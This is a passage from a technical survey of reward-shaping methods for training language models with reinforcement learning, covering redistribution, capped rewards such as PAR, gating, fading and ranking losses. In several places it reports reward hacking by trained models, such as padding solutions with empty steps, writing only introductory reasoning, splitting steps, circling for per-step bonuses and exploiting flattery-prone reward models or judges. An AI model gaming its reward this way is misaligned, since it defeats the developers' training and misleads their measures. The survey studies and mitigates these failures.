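The same gap appears in a proof by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. They trained a "thinking reward model" on about 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces, all with correct final answers, to prefer well-organised and efficient reasoning. They then combined its score with a correctness check:

reward = v × (1 − α + αq)

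Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the reasoning score mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and α is 0.2. By the theorem, this reward has the same optimal policies as correctness alone.

The combined reward can change which policies are optimal. For example, two correct responses with q = 0.9 and q = 0.5 both earn 1 for correctness, so under the correctness reward alone, a policy that always gives the first and a policy that always gives the second are both optimal. The combined reward is 0.98 for the first response and 0.90 for the second, so only the first policy remains optimal.

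The proof uses the reasoning score as a potential. The middle terms cancel, leaving the potential of the finished response minus that of the bare prompt. Zhang and colleagues set the prompt's potential to zero but keep the finished response's, and the guarantee holds only if the finished response's potential is zero. If they set it to zero as well, the guarantee would hold but the bonus would disappear.

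The potential also includes v, the correctness of the final answer, which a half-written response does not yet determine. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies to a fixed Markov potential, one that depends only on the current state.

A weaker claim holds. Because every correct response earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, an ideal policy will still answer correctly whenever it can. A real model, however, may have to trade accuracy against style. A model that is right 95% of the time with q = 0.5 earns 0.855 on average, while one that is right 90% of the time with q = 0.9 earns 0.882. The experiments showed no such loss of accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 46.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with the thinking reward and 44.0% with the correctness reward alone. The method may well be useful,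 but the potential-based theorem does not explain why.

### Moving a fixed total among tokens

Conservation can still help a language model learn if it fixes the total reward for each answer and only changes how that reward is divided among the tokens. The standard theory comes from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which defines two decision processes as strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every episode has the same expected return in both. Such processes have the same optimal policies because every policy has the same expected return in both.

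RUDDER was built for games with delayed rewards. A recurrent neural network reads the episode and predicts the final return after each step. If gₜ is the prediction after step t, then the reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

hₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

A final reward of R − (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) makes the total equal the actual return R, however poor the predictions were. In the ideal case, the expected reward for each step equals the change in the expected return, and the expected future reward is zero, so the learner can judge an action by its immediate reward.

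Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games. The combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 of them and had higher final scores on 29. They caution that redistributing reward can introduce spurious rewards that disturb learning, even though it cannot change the total.

For language models, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score using the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each token. If aₜ is the weight on token t and the weights sum to 1, the reward for that token is

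rₜ = b·aₜ·R, plus (1 − b)·R on the last token

where b sets how much of the score to spread out. The total is bR + (1 − b)R = R.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead ask the reward model to score every partial answer and pay each token for the change:

rₜ = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The total reward is the finished answer's score minus the score of the prompt alone, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. This is equivalent to giving a reward of R at the end and adding potential-based shaping, with the partial scores as potentials and a terminal potential of zero.

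The table applies each method to an invented three-sentence answer with a base reward of 1.0. RUDDER's predictions start at zero and are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 after the three sentences. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with b = 1. The reward model scores the prompt at 0.2 and the answer so far at 0.7, 0.5 and 1.0 after each successive sentence.

| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Correction | Total |
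|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the end only | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | none | 1.0 |
| RUDDER | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Attention weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | none | 1.0 |
| RED | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | none | 0.8 |

A flattering answer with a base reward of 0.8 would total 0.8 under the first three methods and 0.6 under RED, so it would stay 0.2 behind in every case. A fixed total also prevents the padding that Gao and colleagues observed. Under RED, the reward for an empty step is only the change it makes to the score, so hundreds of empty steps add nothing to the total unless the reward model scores the longer answer higher.

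### Optimal totals and the learning signal

Chan and colleagues also give a potential-based proof for a version that adds the attention rewards to the full score. Their potential uses the final score and the attention weights, which a partial answer does not determine, and it equals R at the end instead of zero. The conclusion is still correct because the total in that version is 2R, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. But the doubling also halves the relative strength of any KL penalty, which the version with a total of R avoids.

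Training may not find the optimum even if shaping leaves it unchanged. Many algorithms credit each token only with the rewards from that token onwards, assuming that a token cannot affect earlier rewards. RED satisfies this assumption because each reward depends only on the text so far. A token's credit is then the final score minus the score of the text before that token.

Attention-based rewards do not satisfy it, because the reward for an early token depends on the finished answer. If b = 1 and all the attention falls on the first token, that token receives the whole score and later tokens receive nothing, even though they may decide whether the answer is right. Keeping b below 1 leaves later tokens some credit.

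In the experiments by Chan and colleagues, spreading the score across tokens usually helped. For single-turn dialogue, the average reward during training was 6.55 with attention weights, 6.44 with an equal share for every token, and 5.78 with the score at the end. Most of that gain therefore came from having frequent rewards rather than from the attention weights. The weights mattered more for positive film reviews, where the averages were 8.32 with attention weights, 6.60 with equal shares, and 7.21 with the score at the end.

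Li and colleagues tested how much the placement of reward matters by adding random noise to RED's token rewards and subtracting it from the last token, which kept the total fixed. Training with these noisy rewards still beat training with an end-only reward when the noise was as large as the normal spread of token rewards. Bad placement seems to do little harm as long as the total is right and each reward depends only on earlier text.

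When the reward model is wrong, redistribution helps the policy exploit it faster. Chan and colleagues warn of this risk; their experiments showed no more over-optimisation than ordinary training, but they did not explore the question fully. When Li and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to summarise posts, RED raised the average reward-model score from 1.883 to 1.986, but the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the starting model's fell slightly, from 79.0% to 78.5%.

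A larger failure occurred in a task with separate models for helpfulness and harm. The training reward was the helpfulness score minus the harm score, divided by two. With one training algorithm, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270 and the harm score from 0.852 to 2.049, and the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%. By the training formula, the average reward fell from 0.24 to 0.11. RED had preserved the optimum, but training moved away from it. With a different algorithm on the same base model, RED improved both scores, so the redistribution alone does not account for the failure.

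When the token rewards don't have to sum to a fixed total, small errors add up over a long answer. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) reward each token by how much more likely it is under a fine-tuned model than under an earlier checkpoint. They prove that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in learned reward minus 2Hε, where H is the maximum length in tokens and ε is the largest error on any token. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the learned reward would have to rise by more than 10 before the bound guaranteed any gain in true reward.

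RED's formula contains no γ, so its terms cancel only if the return is also undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, an ingratiating opening that raised the partial score by 1 would still add almost 1 to the return even if the score fell back by 1 on token 500.

### Redistribution methods from 2026

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the rule correctly to conversations. The potential is zero at the start and at the end, and γ is 1. Each earlier turn receives the change in potential, and the final turn receives the outcome reward minus the credit already given, so the total is exactly the outcome reward. A turn that only looks promising can receive early credit, but this lowers the final turn's reward by the same amount.

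*RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes credit among segments of a reasoning trace and requires the weights to sum to 1. It notes that several variants of GRPO break this rule and so change the optimal policy. For example, if the weights sum to 1 for a 100-token answer and to 5 for a 500-token answer, a correct long answer receives five times the reward of a correct short one. Summing the token rewards for each answer and subtracting its base reward reveals the error, because the difference should be the same for all answers to a prompt.

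Other methods redistribute the *advantage*, which is how much better an answer did than expected, for instance compared with its group's average. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) handles several rewards at once and multiplies each reward's advantage on token t by

wₜ = (1 − b) + b × (relevance of token t / average relevance)

The weights average 1, so the answer keeps its total credit. With b = 0.5, a token three times as relevant as average gets a weight of 2 and an irrelevant token gets 0.5. Training raises b gradually from zero, and a cap limits the reallocated credit when several rewards concentrate on the same tokens.

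In *MemCalib*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule to teach models when to rely on stored information about a user. They remove some of that information from the prompt, measure how the probability of each token in the response changes, and move credit to the affected tokens. The average advantage stays the same, but it depends on labels from a language-model judge. A human annotator agreed with 96.7% of 150 sampled labels, but a policy that learned to mislead the judge would still receive the full advantage.

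Conserving the average advantage is a weaker property than conserving the reward. If a four-token answer has an advantage of 1 and its tokens have weights of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the total credit is 4, as with equal weights, but only the first token's probability changes. In general, the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the outcome with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among contributors. The shares add up to the outcome minus a baseline, and the paper proves that weighting each action by its own share gives the same expected gradient as weighting every action by the whole outcome.

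Token weights can also become uninformative during training. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) examines LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. The tuned model stays so close to the original that weights based on the difference between their output probabilities can become nearly equal or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens, while still summing to 1. Lafuente-Mercado suggests monitoring the effective-token ratio, 1/(T × sum of squared weights), where T is the number of tokens. The ratio is 1 when all weights are equal and 0.01 when one token out of 100 has all the weight.

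Token rewards can have the correct sum and a healthy spread and still credit the wrong tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, constructs a case with hidden information in which the same text, actions and rewards are consistent with an action having helped or done harm. Zhang therefore treats judges and process reward models as proxies until someone calibrates them, for example by restoring the state before an action, trying an alternative and comparing the outcomes.

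## Capping, gating or fading a term that is not conservative

Some bonuses are useful only because they are not conservative. A developer may want more varied solutions, a readable format or sounder reasoning steps. A bonus for any of these has to favour some finished answers over others, which conservative shaping cannot do. Developers can keep such a bonus and limit what a policy gains from it by capping it, giving it only for successful answers, fading it out or learning its weight.

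### Capping the reward for an answer

The simplest cap replaces a nonnegative bonus Φ with min(Φ, c). Shaping then adds at most αc to any answer, so it can reverse the order of two answers only if their base rewards differ by less than αc. In the earlier example, the good answer led the flattering one by 0.2 and α was 0.3, so a cap of 0.6 would have limited the shaping term to 0.18 and kept the good answer ahead. The cap does not protect leads smaller than αc, and it gives the same bonus to every answer whose Φ exceeds c.

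A similar limit on the base reward makes it less profitable to exploit the reward model itself. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward model's score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The paper calls a response "good" if annotators prefer it to the reference, which has probability σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model. The aim is a model that produces each response in proportion to its original probability times its probability of being good. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(u/β). With β = 1, this policy achieves the aim if u is the logarithm of the probability of being good.

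Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed score multiplies it by only 1.01. The reward model probably cannot distinguish two such responses reliably, so the smaller shift is safer.

The transformation also changes how rewards add up. A response with a 0.9 probability of beating the helpfulness reference and a 0.9 probability of beating the harmlessness reference has the same total raw score as one with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. After the transformation, training favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. The sum of the transformed rewards represents the probability that a response is good in both respects, provided that annotators judge the two independently.

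The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sigmoid itself, which is bounded on both sides. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), trains on σ(r − r_ref), averaged over one or more reference responses. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one 5 points higher gets 0.993, and one 6 points higher gets 0.998.

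PAR follows two principles. The reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make it hard for PPO's critic network to predict returns. The reward should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because Fu and colleagues found low scores safer to optimise than high ones. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so r − r_ref starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

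The accompanying theorem limits the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)². With the γ of 0.999 used in the experiments, that limit is 1,000,000, which is too loose to be of much use. PAR gives its score, a number between 0 and 1, only once, at the end of the response, so the variance of the return is at most 0.25.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and compared several versions of the reward. The table gives results after one pass through the training data. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's, and the win rates are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored from 1 to 10.

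| Training reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping failed even though it bounds the reward at any moment, perhaps because its limits rise with the running mean. A fixed ceiling worked better. Lowering the ceiling, for example by training on min(r, 5), reduced the reward model's score and raised the win rate, much as increasing the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 did.

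In further PPO runs, training on raw scores collapsed for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while training with PAR remained stable. A Qwen model improved steadily with either reward. To check the automated judge, two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of responses by hand. One preferred PAR's response in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

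PAR does more to prevent collapse than to raise the best result. Fu and colleagues report that it has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint, so a developer who trains without PAR and stops before the collapse loses little. With PAR, the timing is less critical, and the developer can judge when to stop by watching for the reward curve to level off.

PAR also helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a critic, but GRPO's normalization may also contribute. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 0.993 and 0.998 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1, which undoes the levelling off.

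### The best shape under a KL penalty

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask which reward between 0 and a limit B gives users the most value when a KL penalty keeps the model near its original behaviour. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer first commits to a reward and the model then adopts the best policy for that reward and penalty.

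The best reward is a step function that gives the maximum, B, to every response whose value to the user is above the resulting policy's average, and the minimum, 0, to every response below it. This is because raising the reward for a response makes that response more likely, which raises the average only if the response is better than average.

In the paper's example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, using those values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

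A hard step is sensitive to small errors near the threshold, so Wang, Lin and colleagues use a sigmoid centred on the threshold instead. It has the same shape as PAR, but a different centre and an adjustable height and slope. They used it to steer text generation without retraining the model. With one steering method, the sigmoid gave an average reward of 3.37, compared with 3.10 for the unshaped reward and 2.96 for a plain cap, min(r, B). The plain cap did worse because it treated excellent and good responses alike. GPT-4 rated responses generated with the sigmoid at least as good as those from the unshaped reward in 67% of comparisons.

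The proof assumes that the developer knows what users value. If the reward model overrates flattery, a step function gives flattery the full reward B. The paper also proves that the policy's KL divergence from the original model grows at most in proportion to B/β. No response can become more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was under the original model, so a cap limits the policy only if β is large enough. In PAR's main experiments, B was 1 and β was 0.005, which allows a factor of e^200. This leaves the optimum almost unconstrained, so the stability of those runs must have come from how training proceeded.

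### Bonuses that add up over steps

A cap on each step's bonus does not limit the total if the policy can add steps. Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs for the padded mathematics solutions described earlier. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and removes anything positive:

clipped reward for step k = min(rₖ − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, the sensible steps in their example earn 0 and the empty step "ready", which scored 0.12, costs 0.78. Padding now loses reward. *Delta* pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

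delta reward for step k = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets zero because the correctness check already covers it. When the steps are summed, the terms cancel, leaving only r₁, the score of the first step. The policy can still learn to produce a first step that scores well, so the term is not conservative, but the gain is at most α regardless of the solution's length.

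On the MATH benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.6% accuracy when trained on correctness alone. Adding raw process rewards cut this to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and accuracy then fell further. Clip restored accuracy to 30.3%, delta to 30.7% and both together to 31.4%, so the repaired process rewards improved on correctness alone by at most 0.8 percentage points. Penalising length or averaging over it was less reliable, because both could still reward padding in tests on artificially padded solutions.

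In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking to summing step scores. Their method, PURE, makes the return equal to the lowest step score, so extra steps cannot raise it. With summed scores, training collapsed almost immediately, as the model learned to write only introductory thinking, which scored well, and never solved the problem it was given. With the minimum, training on step scores alone matched the performance of training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps.

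The minimum created a different loophole, because an answer with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Cheng and colleagues observed answers with only one step or none. They changed the baseline used to compute advantages to prevent the one-step case, and found that checking the final answer for 10% of the training problems reduced hacking further. Training still collapsed within five updates when the checker accepted some long, repetitive answers as correct.

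Averaging step scores can encourage models to write too many steps or too few. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the answer. Models split simple operations into many tiny steps, which increased the share of correct steps. If 8 of 10 steps are correct, splitting each correct step into four raises the share from 80% to 94% without improving the solution. Another method, which divided step rewards by the number of steps, led models to write one-step solutions. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) acknowledges that its own method, which counts steps by their numbered labels, also encourages splitting and that its fix is only partial.

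The same problem arises when a language model writes the reward rule as code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for grid tasks. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward move, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding in only about 5% of episodes. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.02 at every step has a discounted total of up to 2, twice the maximum task reward for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal also ends the episode and stops the bonus, so such a bonus favours delay. A one-time bonus for picking up the key cannot accumulate, although it can still change which route the agent prefers.

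To catch such cases, Wang, Tang and colleagues ran short training trials and flagged any function whose mean shaped reward exceeded 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. The language model then revised the function, up to three times. Average success on the key-and-door task was 58.3% with the first attempts and 97.6% with revision. Much of the gain may have come from telling the model about common failures, since success reached 87.6% when it received a general list of them without a specific diagnosis. When the first attempt received equally detailed instructions, revision gave no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons. The flag also produced false alarms, and in a small test on another task, removing it raised success from 71% to 100%.

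### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

A gate removes the bonus from answers that fail the main task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use one in DIVER, which rewards a model for solving a mathematics problem differently from the other answers in its group:

reward = v + λ × v × min(d, c)

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d measures how much the wording or formulas differ from those of the other answers, and c is a cap. DIVER also fades the bonus by shrinking its weight λ during training.

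Every wrong answer earns 0 and every correct one earns at least 1. As with the thinking reward in the previous section, a model could still gain by giving up a little accuracy for a larger bonus. Hu and colleagues also cite the potential-based theorem, but the terminal potential is not zero here either, so the protection comes from the gate and the cap.

When Hu and colleagues removed the gate and gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, accuracy fell sharply. Responses grew extremely long because longer text scored higher on diversity. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. With the gate, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.3% to 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, depending on the diversity measure, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO variant without the bonus.

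GRPO weakens λ's control over the bonus because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If every answer in a group is correct, only the bonus distinguishes them. Total rewards of 1.01 and 1.03 then have the same effect as 0 and 1, however small λ is. On problems that the model already solves reliably, it is therefore trained only for diversity until λ reaches exactly zero.

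Gating has the opposite problem on hard tasks. If every attempt fails, no attempt earns a bonus, and the learner is back to the sparse reward that shaping was meant to improve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents that kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form when there was no gate, but received no signal at the start of training when the gate was strict. The paper recommends always rewarding correct structure and safe behaviour, rewarding progress that a program can verify from the state of the website, and gating only extras such as efficiency. The gate can be soft at first and strict once the agent sometimes succeeds.

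A gate is also only as reliable as its check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists Posterior-GRPO, a code generation method that rewards good reasoning only if the program executes successfully. If a faulty program passes this check, it also receives the reasoning bonus.

### Fading the bonus out

Fading lets a bonus guide early learning and then removes it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduced policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), in which the agent keeps two separate estimates for each action. Q is the expected return from the base reward, and H is the expected return from the advice. The agent chooses the action with the highest

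Q(s, a) + ξH(s, a)

where ξ falls from 1 to 0 before training ends. After that, the advice has no direct influence. The agent will reach the best policy for the base reward, however bad the advice was, if its algorithm can find that policy in the time left.

The schedule for fading a term is hard to choose in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can make an agent follow bad advice for too long and drop good advice too soon. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered the second problem in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* when they tested fading on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The agent received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which faded to zero by the middle of training. It did well at first, but its score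 dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Once the bonus reached zero, it could in theory no longer change which policy was optimal, but the agent could no longer find that policy.

Converting the same bonus to a potential-based form also failed. Agents trained with one such conversion never scored a point. This conversion subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode, and because of discounting it has to divide the amount by γ^(N−1), where N is the number of steps. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, this multiplies the deduction by about 23,000.

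Forbes and colleagues therefore developed a correction, called ADOPS, that keeps the bonus but adjusts it for each action. It uses separate estimates of the base return and the bonus return. Let V_E and V_I be the expected base and bonus returns from the current state, Q_E the expected base return after a particular action, V_I(s′) the expected bonus return from the next state, and F the original bonus. The correction starts from

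Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

If the action is worse than the current policy on the base reward (Q_E < V_E), ADOPS adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. Otherwise it adds max(0, Ω).

Suppose the current policy expects a base return of 1.0 and a bonus return of 0.5. An action has an expected base return of 0.8, earns a bonus of 1 and leads to no later bonuses. Its total of 1.8 exceeds the policy's 1.5, even though the action is worse for the task. Ω is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.3, so the correction cuts the bonus to just under 0.7 and the total to just under 1.5. If the bonus had been 0.6, the total would have been 1.4, already below 1.5, and ADOPS would not have changed it.

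Forbes and colleagues prove that the correction preserves the optimal policies if the estimates are exact and the algorithm never settles on a policy that a single changed action would clearly improve. Estimates are poor early in training, so one version phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, this version beat both fading (p < 0.001) and the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). This result comes from a single game, and the method needs critics, which GRPO does not have.

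### Learning the weight

Developers can also let training decide how much a bonus should count. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) replaces the fixed α with a function z that gives a weight for each state and action, and treats the choice of z as an optimisation problem with two levels:

- The policy learns to maximise the expected value of r + z(s, a)f(s, a), where r is the base reward and f is the bonus.
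- The weight function learns to maximise the expected base reward r that this policy earns.

If a bonus leads the policy away from the task, the base reward falls, and the second level should reduce the bonus's weight. To do this, it needs to estimate how changing the weights would alter the policy after further training. Bahrpeyma notes that calculating or approximating this effect adds another layer of optimisation. Later methods learn the entire reward function in this way, or train a second agent to produce the bonus and reward the second agent when the first does better at the task.

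The problem is also ill-defined, according to *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), unless each setting of the weights has a single best policy or all its best policies earn the same base reward. Suppose answer A has a base reward of 1 and no bonus, while answer B has a base reward of 0.8 and a bonus of 1. At a bonus weight of 0.2, both score 1, so either is optimal for the policy and the weight does not determine which base reward it earns. A KL penalty removes such ties, because the penalised objective has a unique best policy.

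Learning the weights of the shaping terms does not correct errors in the base reward. If the base reward comes from a flawed reward model, the second level of optimisation will favour whatever bonus helps the policy exploit the flaw. The shaped and base rewards will then rise together, so comparing them will not reveal the problem.

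## Training the shaped reward to keep the right ranking

A shaping term that distinguishes between finished answers cannot be conservative, and a cap on the term keeps a better answer ahead only when its lead is too large for the capped term to reverse. A ranking-preservation loss instead penalises the shaping term during its own training whenever the shaped reward puts two outcomes in the wrong order. The term may still widen or narrow the gap between two answers, as long as the better one stays ahead. However, a reward can order every outcome correctly and still favour the wrong policy, so preserving the ranking is only a partial safeguard.

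### The pairwise loss

Let y⁺ be the better answer in a pair and y⁻ the worse one, according to some ordering that the developer trusts. If R̂ is the shaped reward, R + αΦ, the usual loss is

loss = −log σ(R̂(y⁺) − R̂(y⁻))

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, so this is the loss used to train ordinary reward models, applied to the shaped reward. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.05 when the better answer scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower.

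In the earlier example, shaping gave the flattering answer a reward of 1.22 and the good one 1.06, while the conservation loss stayed at zero. The pairwise loss for these two answers is 0.78, and training to reduce it raises Φ for the good answer and lowers it for the flattering one. The good answer's base reward is 0.2 higher, so with α = 0.3 the order becomes correct once the flattering answer's lead in Φ shrinks from 1.2 to less than 0.67.

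The average loss can be low even when some pairs are in the wrong order. If the better answer leads by 3 in 99 pairs and trails by 3 in one, the average loss is 0.08. If it leads by 2 in all 100 pairs, the average loss is higher, at 0.13, although no pair is reversed. Counting the reversed pairs separately avoids this confusion.

### Where the trusted ordering comes from

The loss can take its ordering from the base reward, a sparse success signal or human labels, and each gives the shaping term a different target.

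When the base reward R determines the correct ranking, y⁺ is the answer with the higher R. The loss then guards only against the shaping gap. If the reward model scores flattering answers higher, the loss trains the shaping term to preserve that ranking.

A success signal, such as a program that checks the final answer, is usually harder to fool but gives little information. It ranks successes above failures but doesn't rank attempts within either group, so a nearly right answer ties with nonsense. If 5% of attempts succeed, fewer than 10% of random pairs contain a success and a failure.

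Human labels can contradict the base reward, and the shaping term then has to override it. MeRLa's task discrimination loss, which separates preferred answers from rejected ones, uses such labels. Labels can therefore narrow the base-reward gap, but they make monitoring harder. A shaped reward that rises while the base reward falls is normally a warning sign, but here it may be the intended correction.

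The base reward and the label can cancel each other out if they are combined without deciding which takes precedence. If they rank two answers in opposite orders, the sum of the two losses is lowest when both answers score the same.

People may also judge something other than reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses comparisons of single steps in which the judge prefers states with good long-run prospects. In its example, one state gives a reward of −1 per step and is worth entering only because it leads to a large reward later. A reward function learned from such comparisons rewards the state itself, so the policy that is optimal for it stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step forever. Comparing whole episodes reduces this risk, because the judge then also sees the later reward.

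### Learning a dense reward from a sparse one

The clearest early design of this kind is SORS, which Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*. SORS learns a reward for every step and trains the policy on it alone, so the learned reward replaces the sparse one instead of being added to it. The sparse reward serves only to rank trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run. The algorithm works as follows:

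1. A random policy acts for 2,000 steps and fills a buffer with trajectories.
2. The current policy keeps acting, and its trajectories enter the buffer, replacing old ones when the buffer is full.
3. After every 1,000 steps, the reward network gets 100 updates. Each update draws 10 pairs of trajectories, ranks each pair by its sparse return and applies the pairwise loss to the learned returns.
4. The policy trains on the latest learned reward with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control.

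The reward is the average of four networks' outputs, and a constraint on the networks' last layer limits the reward's scale. Memarian and colleagues considered using the learned reward as a potential, which would have guaranteed that the optimal policies stayed the same. They decided against it because experience can erase a potential's effect on learning.

The justification for this training is a theorem about total order. Two rewards are total-order equivalent if they rank all possible trajectories identically, including ties. Such rewards have the same optimal policies in an environment where each action has one certain result. The proof uses the fact that, without chance, the value of an action under optimal play is the return of the best trajectory that can follow it. The ranking is therefore enough to find the best action, which is the one whose best trajectory ranks highest.

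Memarian and colleagues tested SORS on six simulated walking, running and swimming tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They withheld the usual rewards and gave the agent their sum every 20 steps. Over 1 million steps and five random seeds, SORS learned faster than soft actor-critic with the delayed reward in all six tasks. Compared with training on the original dense reward, SORS did worse in HalfCheetah, found a better policy in Swimmer and performed about the same in the other tasks.

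These tasks suit the method because delaying the rewards does not change their total, so almost any two trajectories have different returns and the ranking has few ties. If the reward only indicated success or failure, all failed trajectories would tie, and a shaped reward that kept the total order exactly would have to give them equal returns. The theorem also assumes a correct ranking of every possible trajectory, while SORS learns from sampled pairs. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly meet the assumptions.

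### Ranking outcomes and ranking policies

When outcomes depend on chance, ranking them is not enough to determine the best choice. Suppose one action gives a sure reward of 5 and another gives 0 or 8 with equal probability. The sure 5 is better, because the gamble is worth 4 on average. If the rewards 0, 5 and 8 become 0, 1 and 10, every outcome keeps its rank, but the gamble is now better, because it is worth 5 on average and the sure option is worth 1.

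In text generation, the only such chance comes from the model's own sampling, so the theorem protects the best single answer. But because the model samples, its policy can mix good and bad answers. A model that always gives the answer worth 5 is better than one that gives the answers worth 0 and 8 equally often, which averages 4, and the relabelled reward reverses this ranking too. Always giving the answer worth 8 is the best policy under either reward, but a model that cannot do so reliably may be limited to one of the other two policies.

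Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward. Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, which is not enough in environments with chance. Inconsistent comparisons can reveal more, because the error rates depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, they choose the 8 over the 5 in 95% of cases and the 5 over the 0 in 99.3%. If the rewards were 0, 1 and 10, they would choose the 10 over the 1 in 99.99% of cases and the 1 over the 0 in 73%. Recovering the gaps from error rates requires unlimited data, repeated comparisons of each pair and errors of exactly the assumed form. Asking people to compare gambles, such as the sure 5 against the coin toss, also reveals the gaps.

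A developer who ranks answers by the base reward R already knows the gaps in reward between them, and training only on which answer scored higher discards that information. Training on the probability σ(R(A) − R(B)) would keep it. But the loss would then be lowest when the shaped reward had exactly the same gaps as the base reward, which would mean that the shaping term added the same amount to every answer to a given prompt.

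This is an instance of a general result. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if a combination of these changes turns one into the other:

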